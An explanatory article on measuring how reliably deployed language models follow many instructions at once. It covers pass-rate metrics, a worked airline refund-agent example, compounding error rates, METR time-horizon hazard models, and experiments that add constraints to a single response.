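# Instruction Following as a Reliability Property of Deployed Language Models

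## What it means to follow every instruction at once

Instruction following is a language model's ability to produce output that meets the requirements in its input. Deployed models rarely have just one requirement, such as a word limit. A model that answers an airline's customers or edits a company's code may have to meet dozens at once, and its output is often usable only if it meets all of them. A model can do well on each requirement alone and still usually fail to meet them all, so instruction following depends on reliability as well as skill.

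### Where the instructions come from

A developer who builds a product on a language model writes a system prompt, text that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the user usually never sees. The user then adds requests. If the model can use tools, such as programs that search a database or send a payment, each tool comes with a description, and developers often put requirements there too. The model may also find requirements in documents it reads while it works, such as a style guide or a page of fare conditions.

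A simulated customer-service desk shows how many instructions a model may have to follow at once. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote policies for an imaginary shop and an imaginary airline, and *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes how these policies go word for word into the system prompt. The airline's policy allows five passengers per reservation and, as payment, at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. The number of free bags depends on the cabin and the customer's membership tier. The description of the shop's exchange tool adds that an order allows only one return or exchange, and that the customer must first agree to the details. A second language model plays the customer, who may well ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change of flight on a basic economy ticket. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction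 Capacity*, describes a similar mixture of instructions in AgentIF, a benchmark (a standard test) that takes its instructions from real applications.

A constraint is one checkable requirement on a model's output or action, for example "answer in under 100 words". A rule is a constraint that applies throughout a task, like the airline's ban on changing basic economy flights. Much of the literature uses "instruction" to mean either.

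An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. For example, it might look up a booking, read the result, ask the customer a question and cancel the flight. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its context, runs its tools and determines when it stops. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and its recorded steps are its trajectory. A score depends on both the model and the harness. In *PLE* (2026), an engineering benchmark of 85 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 28.2% in the Claude Code harness and 17.8% in the Hermes harness, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3% and 50.6% across seven harnesses.

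### Checking by program

Measuring instruction following requires deciding whether a response kept each constraint. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree about requirements like "write with a funny tone". *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids these problems by testing only constraints that a program can check. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, including word counts, forbidden words, a set number of bullet points, a fixed closing phrase and the absence of commas. Each type has a verifier, a program that checks whether a response satisfied the constraint.

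To create IFEval's 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to each of a set of plain tasks. They then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under twenty words, and to vary the phrasing. Finally, they edited the prompts by hand.

Even a simple check can wrongly fail a response. A prompt may ask for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model may write exactly that in bold. A program that compares characters finds the asterisks and records a failure. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score, which checks the response as written, and a loose score, which passes a response if any of eight versions of it passes. The versions come from removing bold and italic marks, the first line or the last line, in every combination, including removing nothing. Loose scoring can pass a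 response that opens with a line like "Sure, here it is:", but it also passes some real failures, because cutting a line can bring an overlong answer under its limit.

Leading models now score close to the top of IFEval. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, or about 22 failed prompts out of 541, but also found that scores drop when a model must pass several reworded versions of each prompt. In autumn 2026, the best score on LLM Reference's *IFEval* leaderboard was 96.8, and Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, a small model, scored 96.7. Scores still varied between models in May 2026, when *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) forecast that the ten best would come within three points of one another by December 2027. A near-perfect score on prompts with one to three constraints is real progress, but it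 is weak evidence of how well an agent will follow a policy as long as the airline's.

Many requirements in such a policy, such as explaining a fee clearly, are hard to check with a program, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that decides whether a response satisfied a constraint. Judge models can be far too lenient. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o as a judge with programs that checked the same responses, using prompts that extend IFEval to as many as ten constraints. At five constraints per prompt, the judge found that 81.5% of responses met all of them, while the programs found that 57.4% did. At ten, the figures were 65.7% and 21.3%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer judges may do better, but an error that grows with the number of constraints hides part of the decline that such a test is meant to measure.

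### Two ways to count

Suppose that a tester collects $m$ responses, each under $n$ constraints, and writes $s_{ij} = 1$ if response $i$ kept constraint $j$ and $s_{ij} = 0$ if it did not. The per-constraint pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the responses satisfied:

$$\text{per-constraint pass rate} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The all-constraints pass rate is the share of responses that satisfied every constraint:

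$$\text{all-constraints pass rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The product in the second formula equals 1 only if every factor is 1, so a response that breaks even one constraint scores zero. Harada and colleagues call the two quantities instruction-level accuracy and prompt-level accuracy. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) calls them marginal CSR and strict CSR.

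Five responses to a customer, under four constraints, show how far apart the rates can be:

| Response | Under 100 words | In Spanish | Mentions the fee | Ends with a question | All four kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | kept | kept | kept | kept | yes |
| B | broken | kept | kept | kept | no |
| C | kept | broken | kept | kept | no |
| D | kept | kept | broken | kept | no |
| E | kept | kept | kept | broken | no |

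The five responses met 16 of 20 constraints, a per-constraint pass rate of 80%. Only response A met all four of its constraints, so the all-constraints pass rate is 20%. A manager who checked any single column would see four passes out of five and might reasonably think the system was working fairly well.

The gap between the per-constraint and all-constraints pass rates depends on how the failures are spread across responses. If response B had broken all four constraints and the others none, the per-constraint rate would still be 80%, and the all-constraints rate would also be 80%. The gap also depends on the number of constraints per prompt. In the original 2023 IFEval results, under strict scoring, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of constraints and followed all of them on 76.9% of prompts. This gap is small, as expected when no prompt has more than three constraints.

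Repetition calls for another pair of measures. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next with identical input. The chance that a single attempt succeeds is pass@1. The chance that $k$ separate attempts at the same task all succeed is pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, where every customer with the same problem should get the same correct treatment. (The similar-looking pass@k, common in tests of code generation, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It rises as $k$ grows, whereas pass^k falls or at best stays level.)

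If a tester runs a task $n$ times and $c$ runs succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. Take eight runs with six successes. Then pass@1 is 6/8, or 75%. There are 28 ways to pick two runs and 15 of them avoid both failures, so pass^2 is 54%. For groups of four the figure is 15 out of 70, or 21%. On the same eight runs pass@4 is 100%, because any four of them include a success. By contrast, an agent that always completes three tasks in four and never completes the remaining one also has a pass@1 of 75%, and its pass^k stays at 75% however large $k$ becomes. Its owner at least knows which task to keep away from it.

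### An airline refund agent

An imaginary refund agent, with rules in the manner of the τ-bench policies, shows why the all-constraints pass rate matters to whatever comes after the model. A customer writes to the airline. The agent looks up the booking, talks to the customer, and ends by writing a short piece of JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. The JSON has four fields: the booking number, the amount, the account to pay and a message for the customer. A payment program reads it, checks that the fields are present and that the account is on file for that booking, and sends the money. No employee looks at it in between. The agent has ten rules:

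| | Rule | Effect of a breach | Does the payment program stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify the customer's identity first | A stranger can cancel someone's trip | no |
| 2 | Act only on that customer's bookings | Another passenger loses a seat | no |
| 3 | Check that the ticket qualifies for a refund | The airline pays money it does not owe | no |
| 4 | Pass partly flown trips to a human colleague | The airline refunds a flight the customer took | no |
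| 5 | Respect the refund limit (the price paid) | The airline overpays | no |
| 6 | Pay only to the original payment method | The money goes to the wrong account | only if the account is not on file |
| 7 | List the details and get an explicit "yes" | The customer loses a booking they wanted to keep | no |
| 8 | Refund each booking once | The airline pays twice | no |
| 9 | Output valid JSON and nothing else | The program cannot read the output | yes |
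| 10 | Keep the message under 80 words | The customer reads a longer message | no |

Suppose the agent follows every rule except rule 9 and opens its output with "Here is the refund you asked for:". The payment program requires the output to start with a brace, so it stops with an error. The customer gets no refund, even though the agent verified the right person, calculated the right sum and asked for confirmation. IFEval's loose scoring would strip that first line and could pass the output, but the payment program does not strip it.

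Now suppose the JSON is perfect but the agent breaks rule 5. The customer paid $240 and the agent enters $420. The payment program accepts the entry because it is a number, sends $420 and marks the booking as refunded. The message to the customer gives the same wrong figure, and so do the airline's accounts, which copy it from the payment. Because all the records agree, the airline may not discover the mistake until an audit, if it discovers it at all.

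The agent kept nine of the ten rules in both runs, so each run scores 90% per constraint. If it handled a hundred refunds and broke exactly one rule in each, its per-constraint pass rate would still be 90%, but none of the refunds would fully comply with the airline's rules.

### The objection to all-or-nothing scoring

Some breaches of instructions matter little in deployment. Some rules are matters of style, and a customer who gets 84 words when the policy allows fewer than 80 is not harmed. Other breaches are easy to repair. Vasileva treats the all-constraints pass rate as the measure relevant to deployment because all constraints must hold at once in practice, which is too strong as a general claim. Even on her own scale of partial compliance, a response of 48 words against a target of 50 earns about 0.96, yet it counts as a failure in the strict rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues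 (2026) make a related complaint in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* about ordinary accuracy scores, which count a harmless formatting error and the deletion of a user's files as one failure each.

The choice of scoring rule can greatly change a model's score. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports results on 615 questions under two rules, Standard and the much stricter Complete Answer. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.0% under Standard and 50.9% under Complete Answer. Anyone who quotes a score under the stricter rule should explain why they use that rule.

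One possible remedy is partial credit. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a judge-model template that allows only 0 or 1 for binary constraints, such as exact formatting, but any score from 0 to 1 for continuous ones, such as the level of detail. This gives credit for near misses but doesn't account for how important each constraint is. A refund limit and a comma rule are both binary, so breaking either would score 0.

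Separating necessary constraints from optional ones is more helpful. A constraint is necessary if breaking it makes the result unusable or harmful, and optional if breaking it only makes the result worse. For the refund agent, rule 10 is optional and the other nine are necessary, so the objection holds only for rule 10, and a fair all-or-nothing score would cover the other nine. The label also depends on the use. If the airline's messaging system cuts messages off at 80 words, and the last sentence tells the customer when to expect the money, rule 10 becomes necessary too. Because the label can change in this way, a benchmark cannot fix it in advance. Published all-constraints pass rates therefore overstate failure for some deployments, and only the people running those deployments can work out by how much.

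The argument from repair must distinguish visible breaches, which something downstream reports, from silent ones, which nothing reports. When the payment program rejects the JSON, the harness can return the error to the model for another attempt, which takes a few seconds. Nobody repairs the $420 refund, because nothing has flagged it. Yao and colleagues built both kinds of breach into τ-bench. The tool returns an error if the agent enters a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but it lets the agent cancel a ticket that does not qualify, and the airline policy includes a warning that no check exists. The benchmark's scoring also misses some breaches. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can issue a return without asking the customer to confirm, against the policy, and still receive full marks because the database ends in the right state. A careful test therefore scores compliance,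 meaning whether the agent kept the rules during the run, separately from whether it completed the task.

Engineers can make some silent breaches visible. The payment program could, and probably should, compare the amount with the price paid, but it cannot check from four fields of JSON whether the agent verified the customer's identity. As the refund agent is currently built, seven of its ten rules (1 to 5, 7 and 8) are necessary and can be broken silently, and all-or-nothing scoring seems about right for those seven.

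Severity weights give more detail than a yes-or-no label. Rabanser and colleagues score a violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high severity, though these numbers are a judgment call and reasonable people will choose differently. When one task contains several violations, they count the worst rather than taking an average, so following nine rules does not offset a serious breach of a tenth.

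### Capability, reliability and robustness

Capability is what a system can do, usually measured by average success on a benchmark. Reliability is whether the system does it every time the work requires. Rabanser and colleagues treat the two as independent, so a highly capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one can be dependable within a narrow range of tasks. They count robustness, or stable performance when conditions change, as one dimension of reliability, along with consistency, predictability and safety. The refund agent is capable if it can work out a correct refund. It is reliable if it does so for the thousandth customer as well as the first, following all the necessary rules each time. It is robust if its performance stays the same when a customer writes "I can't travel on Friday" instead of "cancel my flight", or when the booking database returns its fields in a different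 order. An agent that fails one run in five however the customer phrases the request is robust to phrasing but unreliable.

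## How small error rates combine across rules and steps

### The product rule

Suppose the refund agent follows each of its ten rules in 99% of runs, and that breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another. It then follows the first two rules in 98.01% of runs, because it follows the second in 99% of the runs where it followed the first. Each additional rule multiplies the share of fully compliant runs by 0.99, so the agent follows all ten rules in $0.99^{10} \approx 90.4\%$ of runs.

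The general formula multiplies the chance $p_i$ of keeping the rule at each of $n$ opportunities:

$$P(\text{all kept}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n = p^n \text{ if every } p_i = p$$

An opportunity is an occasion when a rule can be kept or broken. A rule that applies throughout a run creates one at every step. If a refund takes 20 steps and all ten rules apply at each, there are 200 opportunities, and the chance of a fully compliant run is $0.99^{200}$, or 13.4%. That count is too high for the refund agent, because the JSON rule applies only at the last step and the confirmation rule only when the agent is about to pay. If three rules apply per step, there are 60 opportunities, and the chance of full compliance is 54.7%. When applying the product rule to a real agent, it is therefore better to count opportunities from its trajectories than to multiply rules by steps.

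| Rule kept at each opportunity | 10 opportunities | 60 opportunities | 200 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 4.6% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 54.7% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.0% |

An airline would more likely start from the other end, with a target for whole runs. Inverting the formula gives the rate that each opportunity needs:

$$p = P^{1/n}, \qquad 0.95^{1/200} = 0.99974$$

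If an agent has 200 opportunities to break a rule in each run, it can break one only about once in 3,900 opportunities for 95% of runs to be fully right. An agent that complies 99% of the time breaks a rule once in every hundred opportunities. Dividing the permitted share of bad runs by the number of opportunities approximates the permitted error rate, which here is 5% divided by 200, or 0.025%.

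Showing that an agent has reached such a target also takes a fair amount of testing. An agent whose true rate of compliant runs is 95% would still produce 58 flawless runs in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate below 95% at the usual 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 flawless runs in a row, which contain 11,800 opportunities.

### When one failure makes another more or less likely

The independence assumption is doubtful for a language model. If the harness drops the policy from the context halfway through a run, the agent may break several rules at once. Rules can also conflict. The refund agent must list a refund's details before asking for a "yes" and keep its message under 80 words, so a message that satisfies one rule is more likely to break the other.

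Even with no knowledge of the dependence, the individual rates limit the joint rate from both sides:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all kept}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

The joint rate cannot exceed the rate for the hardest rule, because a run that follows every rule also follows that one. It reaches this upper limit when all the failures fall in the same runs. The lower limit is 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, and the joint rate reaches it when no run breaks more than one rule. For ten rules at 99%, the joint rate must lie between 90% and 99%. The product rule gives 90.4%, which is close to the bottom of that range.

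With more opportunities, the range becomes too wide to be useful, at 40% to 99% for 60 opportunities and 0% to 99% for 200. An agent with a 99% pass rate per opportunity could therefore complete almost all long runs without a failure, or fail at least once in every run. Telling these cases apart requires counting how many whole runs are free of failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also treats the product rule as a baseline, which dependence can make much higher or lower than the true figure. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly constraints depend on one another in practice.

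The lower limit can be used to set a compliance target for each opportunity. If the failure rates at all the opportunities add up to no more than 5%, at least 95% of runs will comply, whether or not the failures are independent. For 200 opportunities, this requires 99.975% compliance at each, almost exactly the figure the product rule gives. The target may be stricter than necessary, because 95% at each opportunity would be enough if all the failures fell in the same runs.

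Clustered failures raise the all-constraints pass rate, but they don't make the agent safer in every respect, because a single bad run may break several rules at once, for example by sending a stranger the same payment twice.

### Averages over unequal tasks

A second problem arises when a tester pools results from easy and hard tasks, calculates one pass rate and raises it to a power. This underestimates joint success, even if failures within each task are independent.

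Suppose half of the refunds are simple, and the agent follows a rule at 99.9% of opportunities. The other half are awkward, with partly flown trips and several payment cards, and the agent follows the rule at 98.1% of opportunities. The pooled rate is still 99%. If each refund has 60 opportunities, the agent completes 94.2% of the simple refunds and 31.6% of the awkward ones without breaking the rule. The average is 62.9%, while the pooled rate predicts 54.7%. With 200 opportunities per refund, the average is 42.0% and the prediction is 13.4%.

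The general result is Jensen's inequality. For $n > 1$ the curve $x^n$ bends upward between 0 and 1, so the average of two points on it lies above the curve's value at their average:

$$E[p^n] \;\ge\; (E[p])^n$$

Here $E$ is an average over tasks, and the two sides are equal only if every task has the same $p$. The same applies to an average over models. In the example, nearly all of the compliant long runs come from the simple refunds. The 42% is good news for the airline overall, but a customer with an awkward ticket has only about a 2% chance of a compliant run.

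Real tasks differ a great deal in how reliably an agent completes them. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on software tasks that it also times human experts on. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would therefore succeed four times out of four on at least a third of these tasks, compared with the 6% someone would expect if they knew only that it succeeded about half the time.

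Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They call the assumption that all attempts are independent, given only a task's length, "certainly wrong". Their model gives each task a hidden difficulty and adds a correlation $\rho$ between repeated attempts by the same system. If the average success rate is $\bar p$, a correlation of this kind makes the chance that two attempts both succeed $\bar p^2 + \rho\,\bar p(1-\bar p)$. At $\bar p = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that chance is 27.5%, compared with 25% for independent attempts.

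Differences between the rules within a run, by contrast, lower the joint rate. If nine of the refund agent's rules never fail and the tenth fails 10% of the time, the average pass rate per rule is still 99%, but the joint rate is 90.0%, slightly below the product rule's 90.4%. This effect is usually small, and the Jensen effect is likely to be much larger when the tasks themselves vary a lot.

### Hazard rates and the half-life proposal

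The product rule can be rewritten so that it no longer needs independence. Let the hazard rate $\lambda_t$ be the chance that a run fails at step $t$, given that it has not failed before. The chance of reaching the end of step $N$ without failure is

$$S_N = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_N)$$

The formula is always true because each factor already accounts for what happened earlier. The only uncertainty is how $\lambda_t$ changes during the run. If $\lambda_t$ stays at 1%, the formula reduces to $0.99^N$, which falls below one half at 69 steps.

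In 2025 there was some evidence that the hazard really is constant. METR had summarised each agent by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for every minute that a human would need. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the half-life:

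$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

In this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise.

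Ord suggested this happens because long tasks consist of many subtasks, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans did not fit the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would put them at about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but they were still above 20%.

### A hazard that declines

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard with a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution:

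$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^{\kappa}}$$

The scale $c$ stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape $\kappa$ determines how the hazard changes over time. At $\kappa = 1$ the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. Above 1 the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. Below 1 it falls, so a run that has lasted a long time is less likely to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. More capable models had a lower hazard throughout, but their $\kappa$ was not consistently lower.

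This persuaded Ord to drop the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and to take about 0.6 as the extra parameter's typical value for AI agents. Every model's value was significantly below 1, which mattered more than the better fit, since an extra parameter always improves the fit.

The change matters most for high reliability. Write $T_p$ for the horizon at success rate $p$. Setting $S(T_p) = p$ and dividing by the same expression for 50% gives

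$$\frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \left(\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

For $p = 0.99$ the fraction in brackets is 0.0145, or 1/69. That is the 99% horizon under a constant hazard. With $\kappa = 0.6$ the exponent is 1.67 and the 99% horizon shrinks to about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. Three agents with the same 50% horizon of ten hours would then look like this:

| | Constant hazard ($\kappa = 1$) | Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ | Weibull, $\kappa = 0.37$ |
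|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A declining hazard helps with very long tasks but hurts with short ones that must not fail. The estimate is also sensitive to the shape parameter $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.9$, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, the 99% horizon is 1/110 of the 50% horizon.

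The last column is a reason to be wary of extrapolating. If humans have a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours and $\kappa = 0.37$, their 99% horizon is 0.06 seconds, yet people can reliably do longer tasks than that. The Weibull curve may describe human results between a few minutes and several hours, but it can't be right at 0.06 seconds, and the 31 seconds in the middle column is similarly doubtful.

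### Which curve, and how long are the horizons now?

METR itself uses neither of these curves. It fits a log-logistic one, which looks like a symmetrical S when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}, \qquad \frac{T_p}{T_{50}} = \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with task length. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the log-logistic. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success, but Ord reports that at 99% the log-logistic horizon is 20 times as long as the Weibull one. For the ten-hour agent with $\kappa = 0.6$, the 99% horizon is roughly ten minutes under the log-logistic and half a minute under the Weibull. The ten-minute figure is close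 to what the discarded constant-hazard model gives. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

More data could settle this, but Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart where failure rates are around 0.01% would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR's suite had about 230. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

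In METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If every horizon grows at that pace, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 22 months after the 50% horizon does under a constant hazard, and about three years after it under a Weibull with $\kappa = 0.6$.

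The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is easier to see in an earlier model. In March 2026, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon was a little over one hour. Both figures are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon, and METR warned in May that its suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely change the doubling time.

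The choice of curve matters here too. METR tried several alternatives on Opus 4.6, and reasonable ones changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. In one test, METR changed the data so that the model never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, because a few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve at both ends. An airline with a thousand simple refunds to process would care about those occasional failures, and a 50% horizon is a poor guide to them.

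### Does an agent really become safer as it goes?

A declining hazard in METR's data cannot show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a run continues. The data compare different tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take humans, and give only the final result of each attempt. Hamilton points out that longer tasks are generally also harder, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate.

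When tasks differ in difficulty, the hazard can decline even if no task gets easier as it proceeds, as Ord had already noted in 2025. In the earlier example of refunds, the failure rate per opportunity was fixed at 0.1% for simple refunds and 1.9% for awkward ones. The average hazard is 1% at the first opportunity. After 60 opportunities, most of the awkward refunds have failed, so the remaining runs are mainly simple ones and the hazard is 0.55%. After 200, it is 0.15%.

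The time a task takes humans may also be a poor measure of exposure to failure. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than its two-minute tasks, but that difficulty climbs beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the chance of failure per human minute were fixed, difficulty would also climb between two and 30 minutes.

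So an airline can learn little from the fitted shape about what happens inside a run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks, leaves open whether any general theory predicts reliability on such tasks. Testing whether the hazard rises or falls within a run requires experiments that record each step.

### Errors that an agent can repair

Agents often recover from errors, but the product rule counts a run as failed at the first one. If the refund agent looks up the wrong booking, it may notice that the passenger's name doesn't match and search again. Recovery of this kind can make the success rate much higher than the product rule implies.

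Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is always in one of three states. It is correct, contaminated (it contains an error that has not yet done lasting damage) or failed. At each step, three probabilities govern what happens next:

- A correct run becomes contaminated with probability $q$.
- A contaminated run returns to correct with probability $r$, because the agent or a check finds the error and fixes it.
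- A contaminated run fails with probability $b$, and a failed run stays failed.

Let $u_N$ be the chance that the run is correct after $N$ steps and $v_N$ the chance that it is contaminated. One more step changes them to

$$u_{N+1} = (1-q)\,u_N + r\,v_N, \qquad v_{N+1} = q\,u_N + (1-r-b)\,v_N$$

The remaining probability, $1 - u_N - v_N$, is the chance that the run has failed. Wang and colleagues use $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, chosen for illustration rather than measured. Starting from a correct state, 100 steps give these results:

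| Recovery rate $r$ | Errors that end in failure | Not failed after 100 steps | Correct after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 64% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 9% | 77% | 73% |

The other columns follow from the second. A contaminated run stays contaminated until it is repaired or fails, and failure comes first with probability $b/(r+b)$. At $r = 0.25$, that probability is one in six. The agent still makes new errors at the same rate, but only about 0.5% of steps introduce an error that eventually causes failure, compared with 3% without repair.

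Halving $q$ to 0.015, with no recovery, raises the chance of surviving 100 steps from 11% to 31%. Keeping $q$ at 0.03 but giving a contaminated run a 5% chance of repair at each step has the same effect. For an agent that repairs almost nothing, adding a modest check may be easier than halving the error rate.

Recovery slows the decline but doesn't stop it. At $r = 0.25$, the chance of not having failed drops from 64% after 100 steps to 10% after 500. The hazard in this model also rises during a run, from zero at the first step to about 0.46%, as more of the surviving runs carry an error. With fixed probabilities and a correct start, imperfect recovery therefore cannot explain the declining hazard in the Weibull fits, though differences between tasks can. The probabilities may also change during a run, since an agent that reads its own earlier mistakes may be more likely to make further ones.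 Experiments on longer tasks can measure this effect.

Recovery also helps less when errors do damage quickly. If $b$ is 0.5 instead of 0.05, a recovery rate of 0.25 raises survival over 100 steps only from 5% to 14%, because most errors become failures before anyone repairs them. For example, a refund of the wrong amount becomes a failure once the payment program sends the money. A check can prevent this only if it runs before the payment, since a later check can only detect the error.

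Some rule violations cannot be repaired. If the refund agent opens another passenger's booking, closes it and then completes the right refund, the task succeeds, but the agent has still broken the rule that it must act only on the customer's own bookings. The three-state model is the better guide to task completion, but the earlier product of hazard rates applies to compliance with rules like this one, because every breach counts even if the agent recovers.

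## Experiments that add constraints to a single response

Several experiments vary the number of constraints while keeping the rest of the task as constant as possible. In most of them, each constraint becomes harder to follow as others are added, so the share of fully compliant responses falls faster than the product rule predicts from pass rates measured with one constraint at a time. That prediction assumes that a model keeps to a word limit, for example, as reliably alongside seven other constraints as it does alone.

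### Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which Vasileva published in August 2026, is the most detailed of these experiments. She gave 15 models short writing tasks with one to twelve constraints, chosen from 36 types, and used programs to check compliance in all 369,753 cases. One prompt requires an essay about renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, contains no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Other constraints require an exact number of characters, sentences whose first words are in alphabetical order, or the solution to a logic puzzle in JSON.

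Vasileva's software rejects sets of constraints that no text could satisfy, which are about 32% of candidate sets with four constraints and 98% of those with twelve. She also kept the settings of each constraint in the same range throughout. When each constraint was measured alone, average difficulty did not differ significantly between short and long lists.

Averaged over the models, the per-constraint pass rate with $k$ constraints closely follows

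$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

so each added constraint cuts the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it then predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight constraints, models kept 40.7% of individual constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of responses. At twelve, the two rates were 29.2% and 1.4%. Vasileva calls the collapse a phase transition, but the all-constraints rate has no sudden drop, and a smooth exponential curve fits it well.

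The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | All-constraints rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
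| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 55.5% | 24.5% | 14.4% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three constraints or fewer. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models, so the thresholds in the last column probably no longer reflect the best available systems.

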